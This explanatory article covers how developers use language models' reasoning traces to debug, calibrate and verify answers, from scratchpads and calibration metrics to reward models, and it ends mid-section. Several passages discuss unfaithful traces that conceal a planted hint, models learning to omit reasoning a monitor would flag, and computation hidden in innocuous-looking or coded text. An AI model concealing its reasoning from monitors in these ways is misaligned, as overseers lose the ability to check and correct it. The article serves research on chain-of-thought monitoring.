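# How developers use a model's intermediate reasoning to check and calibrate its answers

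## Reasoning traces, and what it means to check or calibrate an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network uses all the text so far, including the user's question and its own output, to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run passes through a fixed number of layers, so the network uses roughly the same amount of computation for the next token whether the question is easy or hard. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suspected that this limit was part of why the models of the time did so badly at multi-step arithmetic.

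For example, a model that answers 29 + 57 at once has to handle the carry inside the network. If it first writes "9 + 7 = 16, write 6, carry 1; 2 + 5 + 1 = 8", the carry is in the text, where every later run of the network can use it.

The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes between the question and the final answer. Some models also run code or search the web along the way. The transcript is the full record of such a run, including the trace, the actions, the tool outputs and the final answer.

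A reasoning trace is ordinary generated text, as the programmer Armin Ronacher explains in his blog post *What Is Reasoning*. It is not a recording of what happens inside the network. Training teaches the model to write its working first, between special markers, and software uses the markers to route that text into a separate stream. Some researchers are also building models with latent reasoning, in which several steps of computation happen inside the network and never appear as text.

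### From scratchpads to trained reasoning

Nye and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained models to write out the working of long addition in what they called a scratchpad. The training sums had up to eight digits, and the test also included nine- and ten-digit sums. On these longer sums, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while larger models with one did better than smaller ones.

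Soon afterwards Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect with no extra training. They put eight worked examples into the prompt, each with its steps written out, and a large enough model then wrote its own steps for new problems. In one problem they show, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. With an ordinary prompt the model answered 27, but with worked examples it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. The method improved results only at around 100 billion parameters; smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with no steps.

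Developers then began to train the reasoning itself. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which the company trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12%.

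DeepSeek-AI then published a training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained its first version, R1-Zero, with rewards only for a correct final answer and for putting tags around the reasoning. Accuracy on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, full of re-checking and changes of approach, although neither was directly rewarded. Readability wasn't rewarded either, and DeepSeek-AI reported that the traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

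Trained reasoning is now normal. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, developers cannot switch it off in several of the company's current models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

### Raw traces and summaries

Users usually see a summary of the trace. OpenAI hid o1's raw traces from the start, citing user experience, competitive advantage, and a wish to monitor the traces in unaltered form. That meant not training them to please users or comply with policy, and therefore not showing them. In OpenAI's later guide for developers, *Reasoning models*, the raw traces remain hidden. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens, which made up 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens in one sample response, and can request a summary.

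Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw text of a model's reasoning. A different model writes a summary of it, and on the newest models developers get an empty field unless they request the summary. Google describes the thought summaries of its Gemini models as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the main exception, since whoever runs one can read everything it writes.

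VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that developers objected when Google replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, answered that the change was "purely cosmetic". That is fair as a claim about the model's performance, which summaries don't affect, but less reassuring for anyone trying to check an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that a summary can drop the hedges, false starts and self-corrections that a reader would use to judge confidence, and can make the argument look more coherent than it was. They did not measure this effect, but findings about raw traces may not apply to developers who see only summaries.

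### Debugging, calibrating and verifying

Developers can use a reasoning trace for debugging, which means finding the step where an answer went wrong. Suppose a model answers 76 to 29 + 57. A developer who sees only the answer can tell that it is wrong, but not why. If the trace reads "9 + 7 = 16, write 6; 2 + 5 = 7", the developer can see that the model didn't carry the 1.

Nye and colleagues were already using reasoning traces to check results in 2021. In one test, a model traced a short Python program line by line and reported the final value. The automatic score was close to zero, but they noticed in the traces that the test was at fault. The scoring script required the result to be named "output", while the model kept using the program's own variable name. Once they scored the value itself, accuracy was 26.5%, compared with 11% when the model predicted the result without steps.

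Suppose the model answers 86 to 29 + 57 and the developer has no answer key. Calibrating means deciding how far to trust that answer. A trace that adds both columns and then confirms the result another way (30 + 57 − 1) seems to deserve more confidence than one that alternates between 76 and 86 and ends on 86 without giving a reason. Developers need to test whether such signs predict correctness.

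"Calibrate" has a loose sense and a strict one. Engineers use it loosely to mean tuning a system, for example by rewriting a prompt or changing the threshold at which the system hands a case to a person. In the strict sense, a model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Reading a trace can help with both, since a missed carry in the arithmetic might lead a developer to tune the prompt, and wavering between answers might justify a lower confidence figure.

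Verifying means establishing whether the argument holds, and an argument can fail even when the answer is right. For example, a trace for 29 + 57 might drop the carry and then wrongly add 2 and 5 to get 8. The two errors cancel, giving the correct answer, 86. With 21 + 57, there is no carry to drop, so the same mistake in adding 2 and 5 would give 88 instead of 78.

An outcome check tests only the final answer, using a reference answer (the answer listed as correct in a benchmark), a program test or a proof checker, so it passes the faulty solution to 29 + 57. A process check tests the steps that led to the answer, one by one or as a whole argument, and would catch both slips in that solution. A verifier is a model or program that checks whether a solution, or a step in it, is correct. Developers train some verifiers, called process reward models, to score every step, while an outcome reward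 model scores only the whole solution.

Models sometimes reach right answers through wrong reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen traces in which Google's LaMDA model had correctly answered a school mathematics problem, and in two of them the reasoning was wrong and the answer was right by coincidence. They also read 50 traces with wrong answers. In 46% of these, the reasoning was nearly right except for a calculation slip or one missing step. In the other 54%, the model had badly misunderstood the problem or lost coherence. Checking only the final answers would not have distinguished these two groups. The samples are very small and the problems easy. The answers were also numbers, which are hard to get right by luck, so lucky answers would be much more likely on yes-or-no questions.

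A new proof or a medical recommendation may have no reference answer, in which case a checker has only the steps to go on. According to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a scratchpad gives outside verifiers more to examine, but nothing in it validates the move from one step to the next. A person or another program still has to check those moves.

### Measuring confidence

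Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, give the strict definition of calibration as a condition on probabilities. If *p* is the stated confidence and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\Pr(c = 1 \mid p) = p$$

at every level of confidence. Nobody can test this exactly on a finite set of answers, so researchers use summary measures. Imagine twenty answers from one model. It states 90% confidence for ten of them and gets seven right, and 60% for the other ten and gets six right.

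Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, with each group weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.7 - 0.9| + \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.6 - 0.6| = 0.10$$

All of the error comes from the first group, where the model is overconfident.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A right answer at 90% confidence contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong one contributes 0.81. At 60%, the figures are 0.16 and 0.36.

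$$\text{Brier} = \frac{7(0.01) + 3(0.81) + 6(0.16) + 4(0.36)}{20} = 0.245$$

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Thirteen right answers and seven wrong ones make 91 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 28 of them and ties in 45, so AUROC is (28 + 22.5)/91, or about 0.55. Guessing gives 0.5, so this model's confidence barely helps identify its errors.

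ECE can mislead on its own. Finlay and colleagues warn that a model which states its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer will look well calibrated while giving no information about which answers are wrong. In the example, stating 65% for all twenty answers lowers ECE to zero and improves the Brier score to 0.2275. Only AUROC, which falls to 0.5, shows that the stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

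The point at which a reasoning model states its confidence also matters. Finlay and colleagues treat confidence before the trace and confidence after it as two different quantities. If a model gets 29 + 57 right in eight attempts out of ten, its confidence before any one attempt should be 80%. Once it has produced a particular trace and answer, its confidence should be close to 100% if the working is sound and close to zero if the answer is wrong, such as 76. The gap between the two figures measures how much the reasoning changed the model's stated confidence.

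### Faithfulness, legibility and monitorability

OpenAI wrote that a hidden chain of thought would let it "read the mind" of the model, "assuming it is faithful and legible". Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what actually produced the answer. Legibility is how easily a person or another model can follow the trace. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of the model's behaviour from what they can see, which here is the trace.

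Suppose the prompt for 29 + 57 includes a teacher's note giving the answer as 86. The model takes its answer from the note, but its trace shows a perfect column addition and doesn't mention the note. The trace is legible and its argument is valid, so it passes a process check. But it is unfaithful, and a monitor looking for signs that the model relies on such notes would find none. Researchers plant such hints to test for unfaithful traces.

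A trace can also be complete but illegible. Under the scoring rules in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), a trace written in a different language from the prompt can be scored as entirely illegible and still get full marks for containing all the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

A faithful trace can be incorrect, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out. A trace with a missing carry may accurately show how the model arrived at 76, which is what a developer wants for debugging. In practice, faithfulness and legibility seem somewhat correlated. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for faithfulness alone raised legibility scores by 1.5 points on average, and training for correctness alone lowered them by 2.1. These shifts are small, and "legibility" has no settled definition. *Measuring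 Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) lists earlier definitions that range from whether a person can follow the text to whether a weak verifier can use it to reject bad answers.

Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the trace. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) measures it by changing something in a model's input, checking whether the model's behaviour changes in response, and then testing whether a monitor can infer the corresponding change in reasoning.

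A monitor can misjudge a model's reasoning even when it has the full trace and a reference answer. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer for 59 security problems, and had it grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the traces of DeepSeek-14B, a small open-weight model, the jury's accuracy was 0.42, lower than the 0.53 it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. In one trace, the model claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted this claim, but two human reviewers rejected it because every function involved stops at the same null character. The humans agreed with each other moderately well across the whole set, which suggests that the material contained usable information that this jury could not use.

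Different kinds of study address different questions about using reasoning traces to check and calibrate answers, and good results from one kind do not make up for missing results from another.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Theory | Why can a checker test written steps, and when does a model need them? |
| Training experiments | Does rewarding correct steps work better than rewarding correct answers? |
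| Error-finding tests | How well do people and models locate a wrong step? |
| Confidence studies | Does reasoning help a model judge its own answers? |
| Intervention experiments | Does the answer depend on the written steps? |
| Records from development and testing | What have developers found by reading traces? |
| Studies of models with unreadable reasoning | What do developers lose, and what can replace it? |

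## Theory: why written steps can be checked, and when a model needs them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Inside a transformer, information moves up from each layer to the next, and forward from earlier tokens to later ones. Information in a higher layer can reach a lower one only through the text, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next run.

Suppose a prompt lists fifty rearrangements of five cups and asks where the middle cup ends up. If the model writes down the cup's position after each rearrangement, it only has to work out one move at a time, because it can read the last position from its own text. To answer at once, it has to do the whole calculation within its layers. It can use fewer layers by combining the rearrangements in pairs, all in parallel, and repeating this with the results, which takes six rounds for fifty rearrangements. But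 each doubling of the list adds a round and the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list will need more rounds than the layers can perform.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. It concludes that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps in a transformer must pass through the reasoning trace at some point, and that the trace serves as the model's working memory.

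Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify "sufficiently long" with a measure called opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out between one readable point and the next, counted in elementary operations such as adding two numbers. For Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, they calculated an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. The bound is 11,662 at the model's maximum length, and doubling the text adds only 20. Each layer uses many of these tiny operations, so the figure does not mean that the model can take 11,662 steps of reasoning without writing them down.

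The limit on serial work between tokens gives some reason to expect that a checker can follow the steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that traces may be more transparent when less of this work happens between tokens, but they did not test this. A model also doesn't have to write small steps. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that developers can train a model to combine several steps in a single run without changing its depth, which would leave a checker with larger gaps in the argument.

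### What the theorems prove

The formal results compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The class NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, as in the pairwise method for the cups. Tracking the cups is as hard as any problem in NC¹. Complexity theorists widely believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it, so most of the results below assume this or something similar.

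Earlier work had shown that a transformer which answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how that limit changes with the number of intermediate tokens. If the model writes *t*(*n*) tokens for an input of length *n*, then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

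Here CoT(*t*(*n*)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with *t*(*n*) tokens. TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve within the given time or memory. The left-hand inclusion holds because a transformer can simulate one step of the machine with each token it writes.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
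|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Little more, if anything; still not whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| About *n* | Tracking any system with a finite number of states, such as the cups |
| About *n*² | Whether a route exists in the network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

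The proofs that limit what a transformer can do require one main assumption, that the precision of its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text length. For the positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention (the part of each layer that reads from other positions), which weights every position it selects equally and cannot select the current token. They also generalise the step that rescales numbers between layers. These proofs show only that suitable parameters exist, and training might not find them.

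Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, using remainders after division by a prime to keep the numbers small. If a network has a fixed number of layers, some expressions are too long for it to evaluate directly, even if its width grows as a power of the expression's length. With written steps, a five-layer network of constant width can evaluate expressions of any length by performing one operation per step and copying out the rest of the expression. The network's effective depth grows with the length of the written solution, and the steps are easy to check because they are in ordinary mathematical notation.

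Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers on these two tasks and two others. Models trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60% accuracy, while models trained on written steps learned to produce whole solutions and could handle longer inputs than those in training.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to real hardware by keeping numerical precision constant. In its construction, each token records the output of one gate, so a trace of *T* tokens can simulate a circuit with *T* gates. The depth resets to zero each time a token is written back into the input. The construction allows a different network for every input length.

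Li and colleagues tested small transformers on a version of the cups problem. Without written steps, the models were right about 20% of the time in most settings, no better than guessing among five positions. With steps, they solved it. But training on written steps also gives a model more information about the task, which might have explained the improvement. Li and colleagues therefore trained a third set of models to predict the intermediate results without receiving them back as input. These models did worse than the ones with written steps on all three tasks that seem to require serial work, so the improvement came from feeding the results back in.

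The theorems support the general claim that long serial work needs written steps, but a developer cannot use them to determine whether a given model needed those steps for a given question. They concern networks that must be right on every input as the length grows without limit. Fifty rearrangements need only six rounds of pairing, which a network with dozens of layers might manage. The exact limits also depend on how researchers model the transformer. Assuming constant precision, Li and colleagues arrived at a class smaller than TC⁰, in which a network cannot compute whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), results for transformers without extra tokens are sensitive to such modeling choices.

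### How errors compound and what a checker can recover

A long solution offers many places to go wrong. Suppose a model gets each step right 98% of the time, provided that the earlier steps are right. The chance that a 20-step solution contains no error is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

Now suppose a checker catches 80% of the wrong steps and the developer repairs each one. The error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of a fully correct solution rises to

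$$(1 - 0.02 \times 0.2)^{20} \approx 0.92$$

The checker will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, it will flag at least one step in 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, of sound solutions. An average solution would produce 0.39 false alarms and 0.32 genuine ones. Because wrong steps are rare, more than half of the flags would point to correct steps, even though the checker is fairly accurate.

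A developer who can't repair steps might discard every flagged solution. About 92% of the remaining solutions would be correct, about the same as with repair, but they would cover only 48% of the questions.

All these figures assume that every step is equally hard, that errors occur independently, and that the checker's mistakes do too. They also assume that repairs always work, that checking never damages a correct step, and that a single uncorrected error ruins the solution. Each of these assumptions fails in real solutions, sometimes with large effects.

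Some steps are usually harder than others. If a model always gets nineteen steps right and gets one other right 60% of the time, its average accuracy per step is still 98%, but only 60% of its solutions are right. Errors also cluster, because a model that misreads the question may get everything after that wrong. In an extreme case, if 2% of solutions are wrong at every step and the rest are perfect, the average accuracy per step and the share of correct solutions are both 98%.

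Correlated mistakes by the checker matter most when a developer checks twice to improve results. If the second check misses errors independently of the first, only 4% of wrong steps escape both, and about 98% of solutions end up right. If both checks miss the same errors, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 92%. Failed repairs also lower accuracy. If only half of repairs work, 79% of solutions are right.

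Other departures from the assumptions help the model. A model that re-checks its work, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did, can correct a mistake before it answers. A model can also answer correctly despite a wrong step, which Li and colleagues allow for in their scoring. So the 67% figure is not a forecast for any real model. To predict how much a checker would help, a developer needs to know which errors occur together and which ones the checker misses.

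### When a model must write its reasoning and when it merely tends to

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's reasoning may show up in its trace. The first, necessity, is that the model can't do some tasks without writing its reasoning out. The second, propensity, is that it tends to think out loud even on tasks it could do without writing anything.

A large current model can add two small numbers in a single run, so the written steps for 29 + 57 are probably a case of propensity, where the model tends to write steps it doesn't need. If the trace shows a column addition with a missing carry and the answer is 76, the missing carry plausibly explains the error. But the model may have worked out the answer without using the column addition. When a list of cup movements is too long for the network's layers to track, the trace must have carried information that the model used to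 reach the answer. If a model gets such a problem right and the written positions make sense, a developer has a much stronger reason to treat them as its actual working.

Propensity is a weaker basis for trust because it depends on habits that training can change. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a penalty for long traces, which might lead a model to skip important steps. A model might also learn that someone monitors its traces and stop writing down reasoning that a monitor would flag. Necessity only partly protects against this because, although some information has to pass through the text, other reasoning that affects the answer can stay inside the network.

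Comparing a model's accuracy with and without written steps gives a rough idea of how much it needs them. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained versions of a Llama model with one billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, the version that answered directly scored 25.5%, and the version that wrote steps scored 61.9%. On commonsense questions, writing steps lowered the score from 68.3% to 62.9%. For that model, the steps were useful in mathematics and unnecessary for most of the commonsense questions it could answer. Even in mathematics, the need for steps varied by problem, since the direct version solved about a quarter of the problems without them.

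The tasks that require a written trace also change as models improve. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives five conditions for monitoring, starting with the condition that the trace must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning. The paper cites OpenAI's disclosure that the range of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without a trace is "greatly expanded". A trace that an older model needed may therefore be optional for its successor on the same question, so researchers have to test directly whether the answer depends on the trace, by changing or removing steps.

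Whether the model needed its written steps matters more for some uses of the trace than for others. It matters most for debugging, because if the written steps didn't produce the answer, the developer may fix the wrong problem. It matters less for calibration, since a feature of the trace can predict errors without causing them, though it may stop predicting them after the next round of training. It matters least for verification, because a checker who can confirm every step of a proof knows the proof is valid, whether or not the model used it to reach the answer.

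Necessity also says nothing about truth, since the written position that a model relies on for a cup may simply be wrong.

### Extra tokens need not be readable

The theorems show that intermediate tokens add computing power. The proofs happen to use readable steps, but a model may gain some of that power from meaningless tokens. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) demonstrated this by replacing the reasoning trace with a row of dots.

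Their main task was to decide whether a list of numbers contains three whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of 10. For example, 15, 75 and 20 qualify because their tens digits add up to 10, and so do their units digits. They trained a small transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters. On lists of twelve three-digit numbers, it scored 100% with dots before the answer and 66%, close to chance, without them.

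The dots work because the network computes something at every position in the text, whatever token is there. At one dot's position, the network can add a pair of numbers in its hidden layers, then search in the next layer for a third number that completes the total. To test whether the network used the dots this way, Pfau and colleagues froze most of the trained network and retrained its last attention layer with fewer dots available. Accuracy rose as they allowed more dots. A reader could not have seen this computation in the output, which showed only punctuation.

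The models did not easily learn to use the dots. Their training mixed dot sequences with written solutions that broke the task into independent sums. When training used only dot sequences, accuracy on lists of fourteen stayed at about 71%, no better than answering immediately. Written solutions in which each step depended on the last did not teach the models to use dots either. The commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens on common benchmarks.

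Dots also cannot replace every kind of reasoning. They give the network more positions to compute in but no more layers, and because every dot is the same, none can pass a result back to the bottom layer. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes this as "wider" parallel computation, as opposed to deeper sequential computation. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. If the usual conjectures hold, no polynomial number of dots will let a fixed network track the cups through arbitrarily long lists.

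For long serial tasks, then, the tokens must contain information, but the model could write that information in a code of its own. When adding numbers, for example, it could write "blue" for a carry and "green" for no carry without losing any computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer can in principle hide a computation in ordinary-looking text so well that no monitor could detect it, although a model would have to learn to do this.

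The argument that traces will be readable therefore depends on training. A model first learns to predict text written by people, and using words in their ordinary sense helps it do that. Korbak and colleagues and Brown-Cohen and colleagues both call this tendency a "natural language prior", and expect it to roughly persist when the model reasons. Rewarding only correct answers does not encourage readable reasoning, which is consistent with the mix of English and Chinese that DeepSeek-AI saw in its traces. The expectation that traces will be readable is empirical, and it could be wrong even though every theorem above is true.

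Measurements of depth depend on the same expectation. Sheffield and colleagues designed their version so that developers can calculate it before training, and the result does not change if the trace becomes garbled during training. The measurement can depend heavily on which states are judged readable, as it does for Google's DiffusionGemma, which drafts many tokens together and revises them in rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* reports that the upper bound on the model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma model if its intermediate states are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable.

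The argument also depends on the model running a fixed number of layers between tokens. A looped transformer runs its activations through the same layers several times before writing a token, so it can do more serial work internally, and fewer tasks will require it to write down its steps.

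## Training experiments: rewarding correct steps against rewarding correct answers

Checking a model's steps may not be worth the effort when the final answer is easy to check, even if a checker can read the steps. Researchers have tested this on solutions to mathematics problems by comparing reward models trained on labels for the final answer with reward models trained on labels for each step. The reward models either select among a language model's solutions or supply rewards for training it further.

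### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind published the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

One version of the model learned from final answers. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, the researchers kept those that ended in the right answer, and the model trained on them for several rounds. Another version learned to imitate people's step-by-step solutions. In the test, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers took the most common answer (majority voting).

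The two versions did about equally well. The one trained on answers got 23.5% of answers wrong, and the one trained on human solutions got 22.3% wrong. Annotators then read solutions to 200 problems that each version had answered correctly. They found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the solutions from the version trained on answers and 11.4% of those from the other, a difference that checking only the final answers would have missed.

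In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The version trained on answers got 12 by correctly multiplying 3 × 2 and then 6 × 2, but between the two steps it wrote "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". Its training would not have penalized that sentence, because the final answer was still correct.

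The annotators often disagreed about what counted as an error. The rates are 7.9% and 4.8% counting only errors that both annotators found, and 31.7% and 18.0% counting errors that either one found. The version trained on human solutions does better either way, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Besides getting different types of feedback, one version learned from its own writing and the other from people's.

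Reward models gave a closer comparison. Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. They trained a process reward model on 1,560 solutions, in each of which annotators had marked the first major mistake. They then used the models' scores to choose among the 96 solutions.

| What the language model learned from | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
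|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The outcome reward model reduced reasoning errors almost as much as the process reward model, although it was trained without step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained to predict only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. The results were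 also similar partly because the researchers had few step labels, so they started the process reward model from the finished outcome reward model.

The scores also helped with calibration in the loose sense. When the researchers withheld the 30% of answers that the process reward model scored lowest, the error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fifth of its original level. For the language model trained on final answers, withholding the same share cut the error rate only to about a third. This may be because a reward model can estimate confidence from the steps more reliably when right answers usually come with right steps.

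### How a process reward model works

Developers building a process reward model first have to decide what counts as a step. Early experiments treated each line as one step. Other kinds of writing have less obvious boundaries. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reports that some developers merge neighbouring steps, while others divide the text according to the model's confidence or score every token.

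Developers next label each step as correct or incorrect. In the faulty solution to 29 + 57 that drops the carry, "9 + 7 = 16, write 6" is correct and "2 + 5 = 7" is the first mistake. Developers often ignore the steps after the first mistake or mark them all wrong, because it is unclear what would count as correct there. They then train a language model to read a problem and its solution and predict, after each step, whether that step is correct. The probability the model assigns to "correct" is the step's score.

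Comparing whole solutions requires a single number for each. If step *i* has score *pᵢ*, the usual choices are

$$S_{\text{product}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad S_{\text{minimum}} = \min(p_1, \dots, p_n)$$

The product of the step scores estimates the chance that every step is correct, provided each score is the chance that the step is correct given the steps before it. The minimum scores a solution by its weakest step. The two methods can rank solutions differently. Suppose one solution has ten steps that each score 0.95, and another has two steps that score 0.9 and 0.8. The product ranks the short solution higher, 0.72 to 0.60, while the minimum ranks the long one higher, 0.95 to 0.8. The product therefore tends to penalise long solutions.

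Developers can use the scores in three main ways:

- **Reranking.** The language model writes *N* complete solutions and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-*N* selection. A variant adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and picks the answer with the highest total.
- **Search.** The reward model scores partial solutions, and the language model continues only from the promising ones.
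- **Reinforcement learning.** The scores become rewards, so training strengthens the kinds of steps that score well.

Scoring more often does not always help. When Uesato and colleagues chose the best candidate after every step instead of ranking complete solutions, the share of wrong answers rose by one or two percentage points.

### Human step labels on harder problems

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their language model and reward models all started from GPT-4, and the problems came from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid step that was a poor suggestion. The labellers could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution.

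The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To get the most from the labellers' time, the researchers mostly showed them solutions that ended in a wrong answer but scored highly under the latest version of the process reward model. Each therefore contained at least one mistake that the reward model had missed. In a smaller experiment, selecting solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as selecting them at random.

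For each of 500 test problems, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions and each reward model picked one. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, and the process reward model's lead over both grew as the number of solutions increased. Scoring solutions by the minimum of their step scores instead of the product made little difference, giving 77.6%.

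The researchers also tested the reward models on 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training. With 100 solutions per question, the process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. On the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, the outcome reward model did worse than majority voting.

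This comparison was still not quite fair, because the two reward models had trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version with much smaller models, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. They took one set of solutions and labelled it in three ways:

- The large reward model labelled each step up to the first mistake.
- The large reward model gave a single verdict on the whole solution.
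- A program checked the final answer.

Reward models trained on step labels were best at selecting solutions at every dataset size. Models trained on judgments of the whole solution's reasoning came second, ahead of those trained on checks of the final answer alone. Part of the benefit of step labels comes from rejecting solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which judgments of the whole solution can also do. Lightman and colleagues attribute the rest to information about where a solution went wrong. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning only that an attempt failed is of little use.

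They also suggest why DeepMind found so little difference in final answers. In their smaller experiments, a few step labels worked about as well as many answer labels, and a larger number of step labels worked better. PRM800K has about eighty times as many step labels as DeepMind's dataset. The harder problems may also have contributed to the different results.

The 78.2% figure measures how well the reward model selected from solutions GPT-4 had generated. Lightman and colleagues did not use the reward model to train GPT-4, and they graded the selected solutions by their final answers, so the figure could include right answers with faulty reasoning. The reward model also missed some mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the question is how likely the bags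 are to end up with the same contents. GPT-4 counted five favourable outcomes out of thirty, but there are ten, because whichever colour Alice moves, Bob can return either of two balls of that colour. The error looks reasonable at first glance, and the reward model did not catch it.

### Step labels from sampled continuations

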